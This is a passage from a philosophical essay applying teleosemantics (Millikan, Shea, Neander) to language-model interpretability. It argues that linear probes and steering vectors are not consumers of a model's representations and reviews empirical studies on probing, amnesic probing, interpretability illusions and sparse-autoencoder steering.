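The saving peaks at one bit when ρ is 0.5. The main experiments use a ρ of 0.99, which saves only about 0.08 bits.

Even so, a one-layer transformer developed the truth signal. Within about 1,000 batches of training, it had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them confidently even after a false first pair. A linear classifier could not tell true sequences from false ones by the activation at the second subject until about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model's predictions began to depend on truth, as it became less confident about the memorised attribute when the first pair was false.

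The attention module roughly averages the vectors for the first subject and its attribute. Training makes each subject's vector point roughly opposite to the vector for its correct attribute, so a true pair nearly cancels out and a false pair leaves a remainder. The model then rescales the whole vector to a standard length. After a true pair, rescaling enlarges the part that predicts the second attribute, which makes the prediction confident. After a false pair, the remainder takes up much of the length, so the prediction is less confident.

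The classifiers did better than always guessing the more common answer only after the rescaling. The rescaling therefore seems both to make truth linearly readable and to adjust the model's confidence. This supports the idea that later computation uses information about truth, but there is some doubt about exactly what that computation uses. The rescaling depends on the vector's length, and the direction a probe finds afterwards could be a by-product of that dependence.

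Ravfogel and colleagues also report a case that suggests a readable distinction need not have a function. In a simplified model with fixed attention, the separation between true and false sequences emerged even when all the training sequences were true. Distinguishing false sequences can't have lowered the training loss, because the training data contained no false sequences. When training could also change the attention, the separation no longer emerged from all-true data.

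The two-stage pattern recurred in small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on simple factual sentences in English. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a full-sized model, Llama-3-8B. The correct answer to a factual question was about 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers, and adding the difference between the two classes' mean activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer. These results fit the hypothesis, but they do not show that Llama computes the signal in the same way as the small transformers. Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism is probably one of several.

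### Whether gradient descent selects anything

The most direct objection is that training is not a kind of selection. Neander's definition of function in physiology depends on the fitness of an organism's ancestors, and weights have no offspring. Garson's looser definition doesn't require copying and was meant to cover processes such as the brain keeping some connections and losing others, but gradient descent doesn't fit it perfectly either. The toy network had a single value for a that changed with each update, rather than a population of values from which training kept the best.

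Training, like selection, holds a useful arrangement in place because of its effects. Suppose a disturbance pushes a from 1 to 1.2 during training. The next update brings it to 1.1 and the one after that to 1.05. If the disturbance pushes b from 1 to 3, b stays at 3. Biologists describe something similar when selection keeps removing harmful mutations of a trait that has already spread through a population. What h₁ does to the output explains the value of a but not the value of b. This seems to be enough for Shea's notion of stabilisation, and it is close to what the etiological definition is supposed to capture.

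The case for consumers inside a model depends mainly on gradient descent. Harding observes that less successful models soon fall out of use, so a philosopher who insists on competition between variants could find it among whole models. But that process is too coarse to explain why a particular later layer responds to a particular direction.

### A network with no history

Under etiological theories, the internal states of Swampman, an accidental duplicate of a person, have no content because he has no history. Donald Davidson introduced him in 1987 as a copy of himself who would talk and joke so convincingly that no friend would notice the substitution.

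The same case can arise for a network. Suppose a random number generator, rather than training, happens to produce a = 1 and b = 1. This accidental network gives the same outputs as the trained one and the same results under every probe and deletion. Yet standard teleosemantics implies that h₁ can represent truth in the trained network but cannot represent anything in the accidental one.

Many people find this hard to accept. Rosa Cao adds that theories based on history fit poorly with intuitions about Swampman and also with scientific practice, since cognitive scientists and neuroscientists posit representations freely. Researchers who study language models do the same. They usually examine a finished model and ask how it works now.

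The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies from defenders of the historical view. Neander argues that Swampman only looks designed, and that habits that serve us well in real cases mislead us about imaginary ones. She and Millikan also compare representation to water. People in 1700 could have imagined water that was not H₂O, but that would not have made it possible. Papineau says that teleosemantics is a claim about what representations are in the actual world, so a merely possible exception does not refute it. Peter Schulte objects that a theory that claims to say what representation consists in cannot allow even a possible exception.

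Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks he can acquire it as he learns from feedback. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, conclude from this that AI systems need no evolutionary history to represent things. The accidental network could not acquire content this way while its weights stayed frozen, because it would not be learning.

The problem matters little in practice for language models, because nobody will obtain billions of working weights by accident, and a downloaded copy of a trained model has its weights because training produced them. But the example shows that tests on a finished model can establish how it uses an activation, but not whether that use is a function. To show that it is, researchers also need evidence about training, such as the order of events that Ravfogel and colleagues recorded.

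### Whether the functions concern the world or only text

Even if training confers functions, these may have nothing to do with the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that pre-trained features represent only word statistics, and that later fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of the model's answers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas language models are selected for producing adequate language, and any connection their training has to the world comes from the human raters.

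The argument is strong for models trained only to predict text. If the toy network's targets come from a textbook with some errors, the loss on the erroneous statements is lower when the output matches the textbook than when it matches the facts. Similarly, in their simplified setting, Ravfogel and colleagues treat the "true" attribute as the one that most often follows a subject in the training data.

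Texts usually pair France with Paris because Paris is the capital, as a defender might point out. But Millikan's theory determines content by the least detailed explanation of a mechanism's success. The match with the text already explains why the loss fell, so the explanation doesn't seem to need the geography, just as the explanation of the heart doesn't need gravity. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the general inference that models trained to predict the next word therefore fail to represent the world. Their case is easier to make for models also trained on tasks with an independent check. When developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, success depends on what the code does, regardless of what anyone has written about it.

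This dispute is about what the representations mean. A later layer whose function is to respond to a signal about word statistics is still a consumer of that signal. But a researcher may then have given the probe the wrong label, such as "truth" for a signal that the model uses as "what texts usually say".

### Whether "use" already presupposes representation

Wu (2026) argues more generally, in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, that teleosemantics can't explain how a physical system first comes to have representations. Natural selection can start without representations, but the theory applies only to states that already have the right kind of downstream use. Wu argues that such use is part of what a theory of the origin of representation has to explain. An account of how that use arose would face the same demand, which leads to a regress.

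Wu argues that some starting points for an explanation are worse than others, in reply to the objection that every explanation has to start somewhere. Geneticists could take the gene for granted when explaining heredity, but nobody could explain the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication.

The toy network suggests a better answer, which doesn't require the output unit to treat h₁ as being about anything at any stage. Before training, the output already depends on h₁, because its formula contains h₁. This dependence is only arithmetic, so we can describe it without mentioning content. Training then adjusts a because of its effect on the loss, and h₁ acquires its function in the process.

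Wu would probably say that this describes the physical basis of representation without explaining why it counts as representation. Wu requires the later use to be sensitive to what a state is about, and requires the system's own organisation, rather than an outside observer, to recognise errors. The toy network fails the second requirement because the loss belongs to the training procedure and is absent once training ends. The frog probably doesn't meet it either, since a frog that swallows a pellet may never register a mistake. A teleosemanticist can reasonably refuse a standard that excludes the simple cases the theory was built to explain, and can say that being a representation is simply a matter of having the right history of use. Wu's criticism then becomes a disagreement about whether that is what representation is, which the chain rule can't settle.

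## Why a probe trained afterwards is not a consumer

A linear probe resembles a consumer in two ways. It responds to an activation, and it owes its weights to training, as a model's later layers do. The argument that it is nevertheless not a consumer has four premises:

1. A mechanism is a consumer of a representation only if its responses help to explain why the producer makes that representation as it does.
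2. Researchers fit the probe after the model's weights have stopped changing, so the probe's responses explain nothing about those weights.
3. No later layer receives the probe's output, so the probe contributes nothing to what the model does.
4. The researcher chooses the labels, so what the probe's output means depends on her.

On Millikan's theory, a probe's timing is enough to rule it out as a consumer, because a consumer must help to explain the signal and the probe comes too late to do so. Nanay's theory is about what a part would contribute now rather than its history, so there it also matters that the model never receives the probe's output. Even if we called the probe a consumer, we could not use its label to work out what the activation represents for the model.

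### The bat and the frog

Male túngara frogs call from ponds at night, and females follow the calls to find a mate. Fringe-lipped bats follow the same calls to find and eat the callers. Both the females and the bats benefit, but males call because earlier callers attracted females, not because they attracted bats. This makes the females consumers of the call and the bats eavesdroppers.

The bats influence the call. A male on his own often leaves out the short "chuck" notes that make a call more attractive to females, and biologists have explained this partly by the fact that bats also prefer calls with chucks. But helping to explain a signal's form is not enough to make the bat a consumer. Millikan also requires that one of the producer's functions be to help the consumer perform its own function. The bats help to explain why frogs call less conspicuously than they might, but only because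 calling puts the frogs in danger.

A probe has even less influence on the model than the bat has on the frog. Over many generations, bats have changed how frogs call, but fitting a probe doesn't change the model at all.

### What freezing the weights removes

The mathematics of fitting a probe makes this precise. Let t be the label, 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and let p be the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. With the logistic loss, the gradients for the probe's weights w and for an upstream weight θ in the model are

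∂L/∂w = (p − t) · h,

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (p − t) · wᵢ · (∂hᵢ/∂θ).

The researcher uses the first gradient to improve the probe and never applies the second. During the model's own training, gradients like the second one made early layers adapt to later ones. The model's weights are now frozen, so the activation can't adapt to the probe. If the researcher trained the probe and the model together, the second gradient would update the model's weights, and this argument would no longer apply.

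If she fits another probe with the labels "true" and "false" swapped, or one that detects whether a sentence contains the letter "e", the model's weights stay exactly the same. In the toy network, by contrast, reversing the sign of the output weight reversed the sign that the earlier layer learned.

The model's training can still account for some of a probe's accuracy. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, trace three causal routes from the facts a probe detects to the probe's accuracy. The facts influenced the text the model was trained on, they supply the labels for fitting the probe, and they supply the labels for scoring it. Only the route through the training text involves what the model learned.

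To isolate that route, Jin and Rinard studied a transformer with 350 million parameters, trained on short programs that move a robot around an 8×8 grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program, and they used probes to try to recover the states in between. They compared two sets of labels for the same activations, one based on the real meanings of the instructions and the other on invented meanings. If the invented labels are inherently at least as easy to learn, but a probe does better on the real ones, the model's training must be responsible for some of the accuracy. From this test, Jin and Rinard conclude that their model had learned to represent the intermediate states. If they are right, training put the information into the activations, but the probe was still not involved in that training.

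### Tracks in the snow

Millikan distinguishes natural signs from intentional signs. Tracks in snow can be a natural sign that a quail has passed, because quail leave such tracks. The quail has no mechanism whose function is to inform anyone by leaving them. A beaver's splash is an intentional sign, because its producer and its consumer have adapted to each other.

The same thing can be both an intentional sign and a natural sign. The frog's call is an intentional sign for females and a natural sign of food for bats. Likewise, an activation may be an intentional sign for a later layer while a researcher with a probe treats it as a natural sign. The argument about probes therefore shows only that the probe doesn't make the activation a representation, not that the activation represents nothing.

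On Millikan's later account, a natural sign is reliable within a limited region. Certain tracks may mean quail in one wood, even though pheasants leave identical tracks in the next. A probe's training data restricts it in a similar way. For example, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 questions to the model Qwen3-14B. The questions were supposed to require deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (abduction is inference to the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

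However, the questions of each type came from a single test collection. A probe for "deductive" was therefore also a probe for "taken from the LogiQA collection", and a probe trained to identify the collection scored 100% too. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected the format of the questions. Their evidence is that accuracy fell to chance when they removed everything that a linear formula could predict from the collection, the number of answer options, and the response length.

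This evidence is weaker than it looks. Reasoning type and collection coincided perfectly, so the procedure would also have removed a genuine signal of type. The result does show that we can't tell from perfect accuracy which of the two labels is right.

### Labels that did not exist during training

Some labels can't have had a role in the model's history. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary, so "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it occurred.

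A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores "selectivity", and recommend probes with high selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points, and the neural network's was 4.5. Hewitt and Liang attribute success on the random tags to the probe's own ability to memorise.

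Hewitt and Liang invented these arbitrary number tags after ELMo was trained, so no part of ELMo can have had the function of signalling them. A linear probe still recovered the tags for most words. If this success were enough to make the probe a consumer, ELMo's activations would have represented the tags before they existed.

Other researchers dispute that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't encode random labels. The objection is reasonable, because each random tag depends only on the word, so an activation that encodes the word's identity already contains the information the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) instead treats probing as estimating how much information the activations and the property share, and rejects the usual preference for simple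 probes. It cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a network can't add information about a sentence's grammar that its input lacked. On either view, decodable information may come from the input and have no function in the model.

The choice of labels also makes errors hard to identify. Suppose a truth probe gives p = 0.9 for a false statement. The activation may misrepresent the statement, the probe may have misread a correct activation, or the activation may have nothing to do with truth. The probe's score measures only whether p matches the researcher's label. To decide between these possibilities, a teleosemanticist would look at the function of the later layers that use the activation.

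Harding holds that an activation represents a property only if it could also misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this condition and argues that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing. Teleosemanticists can't easily drop it, since explaining error is one of their main aims. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao observe that theorists who discuss false signals implicitly rely on something richer than the information the signals carry, and they propose a notion of "functional content" to make it precise.

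### Functions that come from a designer

One could reply that the probe does have a function, because a researcher built it to detect truth. Millikan allows for such functions and calls them derived, because a tool gets them from a person's intention. If somebody picks up a screwdriver to drive a particular screw, driving that screw becomes a function of the screwdriver on that occasion.

A probe can have such a function, and its output p can represent "this statement is probably true" to the researcher who uses it. But her intentions give a function only to the probe, not to the layer that produces the activation, just as the invention of the stethoscope did not make thumping a function of the heart.

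The objection can also be made without mentioning intentions. Gradient descent adjusted the probe's weights based on their effect on its errors, so on Shea's theory feedback may have given the probe a function of its own. This is plausible, but the probe is then much like the bat, which also has a history of successful responses. The probe's history explains why it responds to the activation as it does, but not why the model produces that activation.

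Some theorists think that adaptation on the receiving side is enough. Stegmann holds that consumers alone determine whether an animal signal is a representation and what it represents, even if the producer doesn't cooperate. On this view, the bat might count as a consumer of the frog's call, which would presumably mean to the bat that food is nearby. In *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, Withrington objects that looking only at what benefits the receiver gives animal signals implausible contents. A supporter of Stegmann could answer that one call may have different contents for different receivers.

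Even if that answer is right, it doesn't help much with claims about what a model believes. What the call means to a bat doesn't explain why a female frog approaches it. In the same way, the content an activation has for a researcher with a probe would not explain what the model does next.

### The experimenter as receiver

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about brain scans. In a typical decoding study, a person looks at pictures in a scanner while researchers record activity in many small regions of the brain. The researchers then train a classifier to predict from the recordings which kind of picture the person saw. If it succeeds, they often say that those regions represent the kind of thing pictured.

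In *Is Neuroimaging Measuring Information in the Brain?* (2016), de-Wit and colleagues object that information, in Claude Shannon's theory of communication, passes to a receiver. In most decoding studies the receiver is the experimenter, but the question about the brain is what the rest of the cortex can receive from the region. The two can easily differ, because the experimenter can train the classifier using a record of which picture was on the screen during each recording, and the rest of the brain has no such record.

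Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, in *Decoding the Brain* (2019), call the inference behind these studies "the decoder's dictum". The dictum is that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. They argue that the dictum is false, because classifiers use whatever differences are available, including some that the brain may not use. They suggest that decoding would be better evidence if the decoded patterns also predicted the subject's behavior.

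Neither paper's argument depends on teleosemantics. Both would apply to a theory that only requires a representation to be used now, whatever its history. They are therefore useful against the weaker claim that, although a probe isn't a consumer, its success proves that the model contains one.

### Information that the task does not need

One way to test the weaker claim is to train a network on a task that makes some property useless, then check whether a probe can still find that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) with networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They trained the others on the same number of ordinary pairs.

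The probes then had to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after ordinary training, with chance at 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Most of this information probably came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. Tense may well have been useful in the training that produced those vectors. Ravichander and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random starting vectors. Accuracy fell sharply, to 63.1% and 63.8%, but was still above chance and nearly the same for both kinds of training. In an artificial task about the first letters of strings, they also inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The probes detected it well above chance, although it was useless for the task. These networks were small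 and the probes were not linear, but the experiments show that a network can carry information that doesn't help with the task it was trained on.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from the activations of BERT, a transformer already trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left of the activation. They repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activation to the part of BERT that predicts the word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

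All figures in the table are percentages. The columns for word prediction show how often BERT gave the correct word.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
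| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probes detected phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing information about broad parts of speech harmed prediction far more than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The last row is weak evidence because the procedure deleted 738 of the activation's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random was almost as harmful. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance, although six is too few to rule one out.

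Phrase boundaries are a less clear case than they first appear. In the experiment in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time, but in training the word was mostly hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases end reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 57.3%. This suggests that BERT makes slight use of phrase boundaries. On an etiological theory, this second test matters more, because functions come from what the activations did during training.

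The tests also cover only the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries, so the information could still be decodable when the model no longer needs it. Nor can a probe reliably show where a network uses information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, whereas interventions had their largest single-layer effect at layer 5.

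### Whether a linear probe copies the model's own readout

People who accept all this sometimes make an exception for linear probes. Neuroscientists have long defended linear classifiers by arguing that a neuron roughly adds up weighted inputs, so it could do what the classifier does. This defence is better for transformers than for brain scans, because a model's later layers receive the same activation as the probe, whereas no neuron receives the scanner's measurements.

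Still, having the same form does not make the probe part of the model. A microphone that responded to exactly the same frequencies as a female frog's ear would not help explain why male frogs call. At most, the shared form could make the probe a stand-in for a consumer, but only if its weights picked out a direction that the model uses. That direction would be one of very many in an activation with thousands of entries.

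Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how the choice can go wrong. They gave Llama-2-7B the names of people born between 1900 and 1999 and asked it to complete sentences of the form "… was born in 19". They fitted linear probes to predict the year of birth from the activation at the end of the name, and also searched for the direction that the model uses. To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with the component from another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the second person's.

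The plainest probe minimised only the squared error. It fitted the data best, but its direction was 84.7° from the one found by intervention, so the two were nearly perpendicular. Swapping components along the probe's direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping them along the direction found by intervention reduced the error to 6.4.

The formula for the probe's weights explains the failure. For each of the uncorrelated directions into which one can divide the activations, the weight is

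w = cov / (var + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the activation's component along that direction and the target, var is the variance of that component, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. The plain probe has λ = 0. Suppose that with 100 examples, a direction that matters to the model has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1.6, which gives it a weight of 0.4. An irrelevant direction hardly varies at all, with a variance of 0.0001. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, chance alone will typically give this direction a covariance of about 0.001. Its weight is then 0.001/0.0001 = 10, or 25 times as large. With λ/n at 0.1, the two weights become 0.39 and 0.01, and the relevant direction dominates.

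Testing on new examples would have revealed the problem with the plain probe for Llama, because its squared error rose from 0.05 on the examples used for fitting to 0.38 on others. The same test would not have helped with a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, where the plain probe predicted unseen cases about ten times as accurately as the penalised one but still had almost no effect on the output.

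Penalised probes were much better substitutes for the direction found by intervention. In Llama, the best one came within 26.3° of that direction and reduced the error in the predicted decade to 7.1. But Emneby and colleagues chose its penalty by testing the effects on the model, so they did not identify this probe by decoding alone. Their results also concern numerical targets, whereas most probes, including truth probes, sort examples into classes.

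In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling the model to answer factual questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few components from a set of 16,384. They ranked the components by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 22 components were in the top 200 of both rankings, though this was more than the two or three expected by chance.

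Removing 16 components near the top of both rankings changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random ones changed 1%. The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the components on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the shared components changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only components changed 8.5%.

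Part of the mismatch also comes from the ranking, which ignores how active each component is. When the researchers accounted for activity, intervening on 16 of the components that contributed most to the probe's score changed 17.6% of answers. Some of what this probe detects seems to affect the model's answers, but it took an intervention to find out which part.

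## Why a steering vector is not a consumer

A steering vector, unlike a probe, affects the model. But a consumer must at least respond to a representation, and a steering vector can't, because it is the same list of numbers whether the model is processing a sentence about France or one about bats.

A steering vector takes the place of the producer. Suppose a biologist plays a recording of a beaver's splash and the beavers nearby dive. The loudspeaker has replaced the beaver that slaps the water, and the diving beavers are still the consumers. The vector also resembles the recording in its origin, since researchers usually compute it from activations that the model produced earlier. But it is only a substitute for a producer, because Millikan's producers have the function of helping their consumers, and any function the vector has comes from the researcher's plans.

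Dretske's bacteria are a well-known example of this kind of interference. These ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that pull them toward magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experimenter can lead them upward to their death by holding a bar magnet nearby. The experiment shows how the bacteria steer, but it doesn't make the bar magnet a user of their signal. If anything uses the signal, it is the bacterium, whose path depends on which way its magnetosomes pull.

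The comparison is slightly loose, because the bar magnet acts on the bacterium's own sensor, while a steering vector changes a signal the model has already produced. Brain stimulation is a closer comparison. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, made people see something like a face, even though the electrode itself does not recognise faces.

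### What a steering effect establishes

If the output changes when a researcher adds a steering vector v, some later part of the model responds to a change of that size in that direction. A probe could not have established this. But a claim that the model represents the feature named on the vector's label also requires that:

- activations vary along v when nobody is steering;
- the later layers use this ordinary variation;
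- the content of the variation is what the label says.

A steering effect alone is compatible with the failure of any of them.

### Dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction dormant if swapping its values between ordinary inputs barely changes the output, but some other value would change it a lot. The third entry of the earlier toy network was dormant because it was always zero but had a weight of 5. Steering along a dormant direction changes the output, but in ordinary runs the direction carries no signal for a later layer to consume. Dormancy depends on the inputs, so a direction that is dormant in one experiment may be active on other texts.

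A direction can also mislead when the activations do vary along it. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that turns a number x into the activation h = (x, 0, x) and then computes the output

y = 2·h₂ + h₃,

which always equals x. The output ignores h₁, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. Now consider the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes the ignored entry with the dormant one. The activation varies along it whenever x changes, so a probe could recover x from it perfectly. Steering along it works too. When x is 1, adding (2, 2, 0) turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output rises from 1 to 5. Yet the ordinary variation along this direction never reaches the output, because all of it lies in h₁.

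When x is 5, the activation is (5, 0, 5). We added (2, 2, 0) to the first activation because that makes it match this one along the chosen direction. Researchers call this kind of edit activation patching, because it copies a value from one run of the model into another. The patch makes the network behave as if x were 5, but through a route that the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion.

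They report a real case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. It had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to pick out the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups, but the earlier research found no significant contribution from it.

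Makelov and colleagues automatically searched this MLP for a direction that would shift the model towards the wrong name when they patched along it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. They ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8. The middle column of the table shows how far the model's preference for the right name fell, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. A fall of 100% means the model had no preference on average, and a larger fall means it preferred the wrong name.

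| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by the search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction, without the part that the main later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
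| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions inside the MLP have no effect on the output, because the next matrix sends them to zero. If the model used the MLP direction, removing the part of it that lies in these dimensions should have made little difference, but it removed most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident of the right answer. All three edits worked in the residual stream.

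Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. No part of a random layer has the function of signalling the order of two names, so a successful edit isn't enough to show that a direction has such a function.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which several of them had helped to develop. They object to the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how a network works. The small network can equally well be described as computing x − x + x, with two extra copies of the input that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description fits the small network but find it implausible for real models, where nearly every MLP between two communicating parts would have to contain a cancelling pair.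 Millikan's theory gives another reason to prefer the simpler description, because it ties content to the least detailed explanation of success, and two contributions that always cancel add detail without explaining anything.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ineffective part of a direction is a bad test, because even h₃ fails it. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), overlaps with (0, −1, 2), which has no effect on the output. When they remove the overlap and patch from x = 5 into x = 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 rather than to 5, which is 20% of the original effect. By the same calculation, the illusory direction keeps 40%. Rescaling what is left of each direction to unit length restores the full effect of both. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in this network, where the output depends on a single combination of entries. It is more informative for GPT-2, whose MLP passes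 on up to 768 dimensions. The result for the whole MLP doesn't depend on this test.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the size of the effect is more serious. The MLP edit made GPT-2 predict the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a model whose probability for the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost about half its preference by this measure but still gives the same answer. But GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a fall of 46.7% by the same measure would reduce those to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a single part can matter even if editing it doesn't change the answer.

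When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the edits had the intended effect 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues found that the MLP's activations along their direction differ between the two orders, but mainly in the part that cannot affect the output. The two groups also disagree about what to call an edit that relies on this difference, but under either description, the edit's success doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the direction.

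### Detecting a concept and producing it

Even if the model uses the ordinary variation along a direction, the researcher's label for it may be wrong. Similarly, the bar magnet experiment can't show whether the bacteria's magnetosomes indicate magnetic north or water without oxygen, because the magnet would redirect the bacteria in the same way in either case. If the magnetosomes indicate magnetic north, the bacteria that swim to their death haven't misrepresented anything, since they have followed the local magnetic field correctly. Millikan's theory favours water without oxygen, because reaching it benefited earlier bacteria.

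With language models, it is often unclear whether a direction detects a concept in the text or makes the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined this with the components that sparse autoencoders find in activations. Each component has a vector, and multiplying the vector by the model's final matrix gives a list of the tokens it most favours. Arad and colleagues gave every component two scores:

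- The input score is the proportion of the tokens that most strongly activate the component that are also on its list of favoured tokens.
- The output score measures how much more probable the favoured tokens become when researchers amplify the component after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

They scored 100 random components from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, components tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few components scored highly on both.

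One component in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it didn't make the model write about anything primary, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over. Arad and colleagues count this as a failure to steer, but "school" is a reasonable next word if the component represents that the last word was "primary". Later layers may therefore still use a component with a low output score, but for something other than producing the word on its label.

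A component in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess. The component did not respond mainly to words for hair, though "hair" is a natural label for it. Millikan distinguishes descriptive representations, which are like beliefs, from directive ones, which are like desires, and allows that some are both. If this component represents anything, it is probably closer to a directive to write about hair than to a belief that hair is present. Steering with it may change what the model writes without changing what the model represents as true.

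Choosing components by what activates them also leads to weak steering. When Arad and colleagues steered with unselected components, texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens that the component favoured. The average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only components with output scores of at least 0.9. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score also measures whether the favoured tokens become more likely.

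AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering, is a better check. The scores below are for layers 20 and 31 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, and higher is better. The first three rows come from the AxBench paper and the last two from Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Adding a difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
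| Autoencoder components | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder components, Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the creators' scores. Relative to their own unfiltered run, the gain is about 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The best of these results is about half as good as asking the model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports, for several steering methods and tasks, that the components whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

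### Intervention as evidence of use

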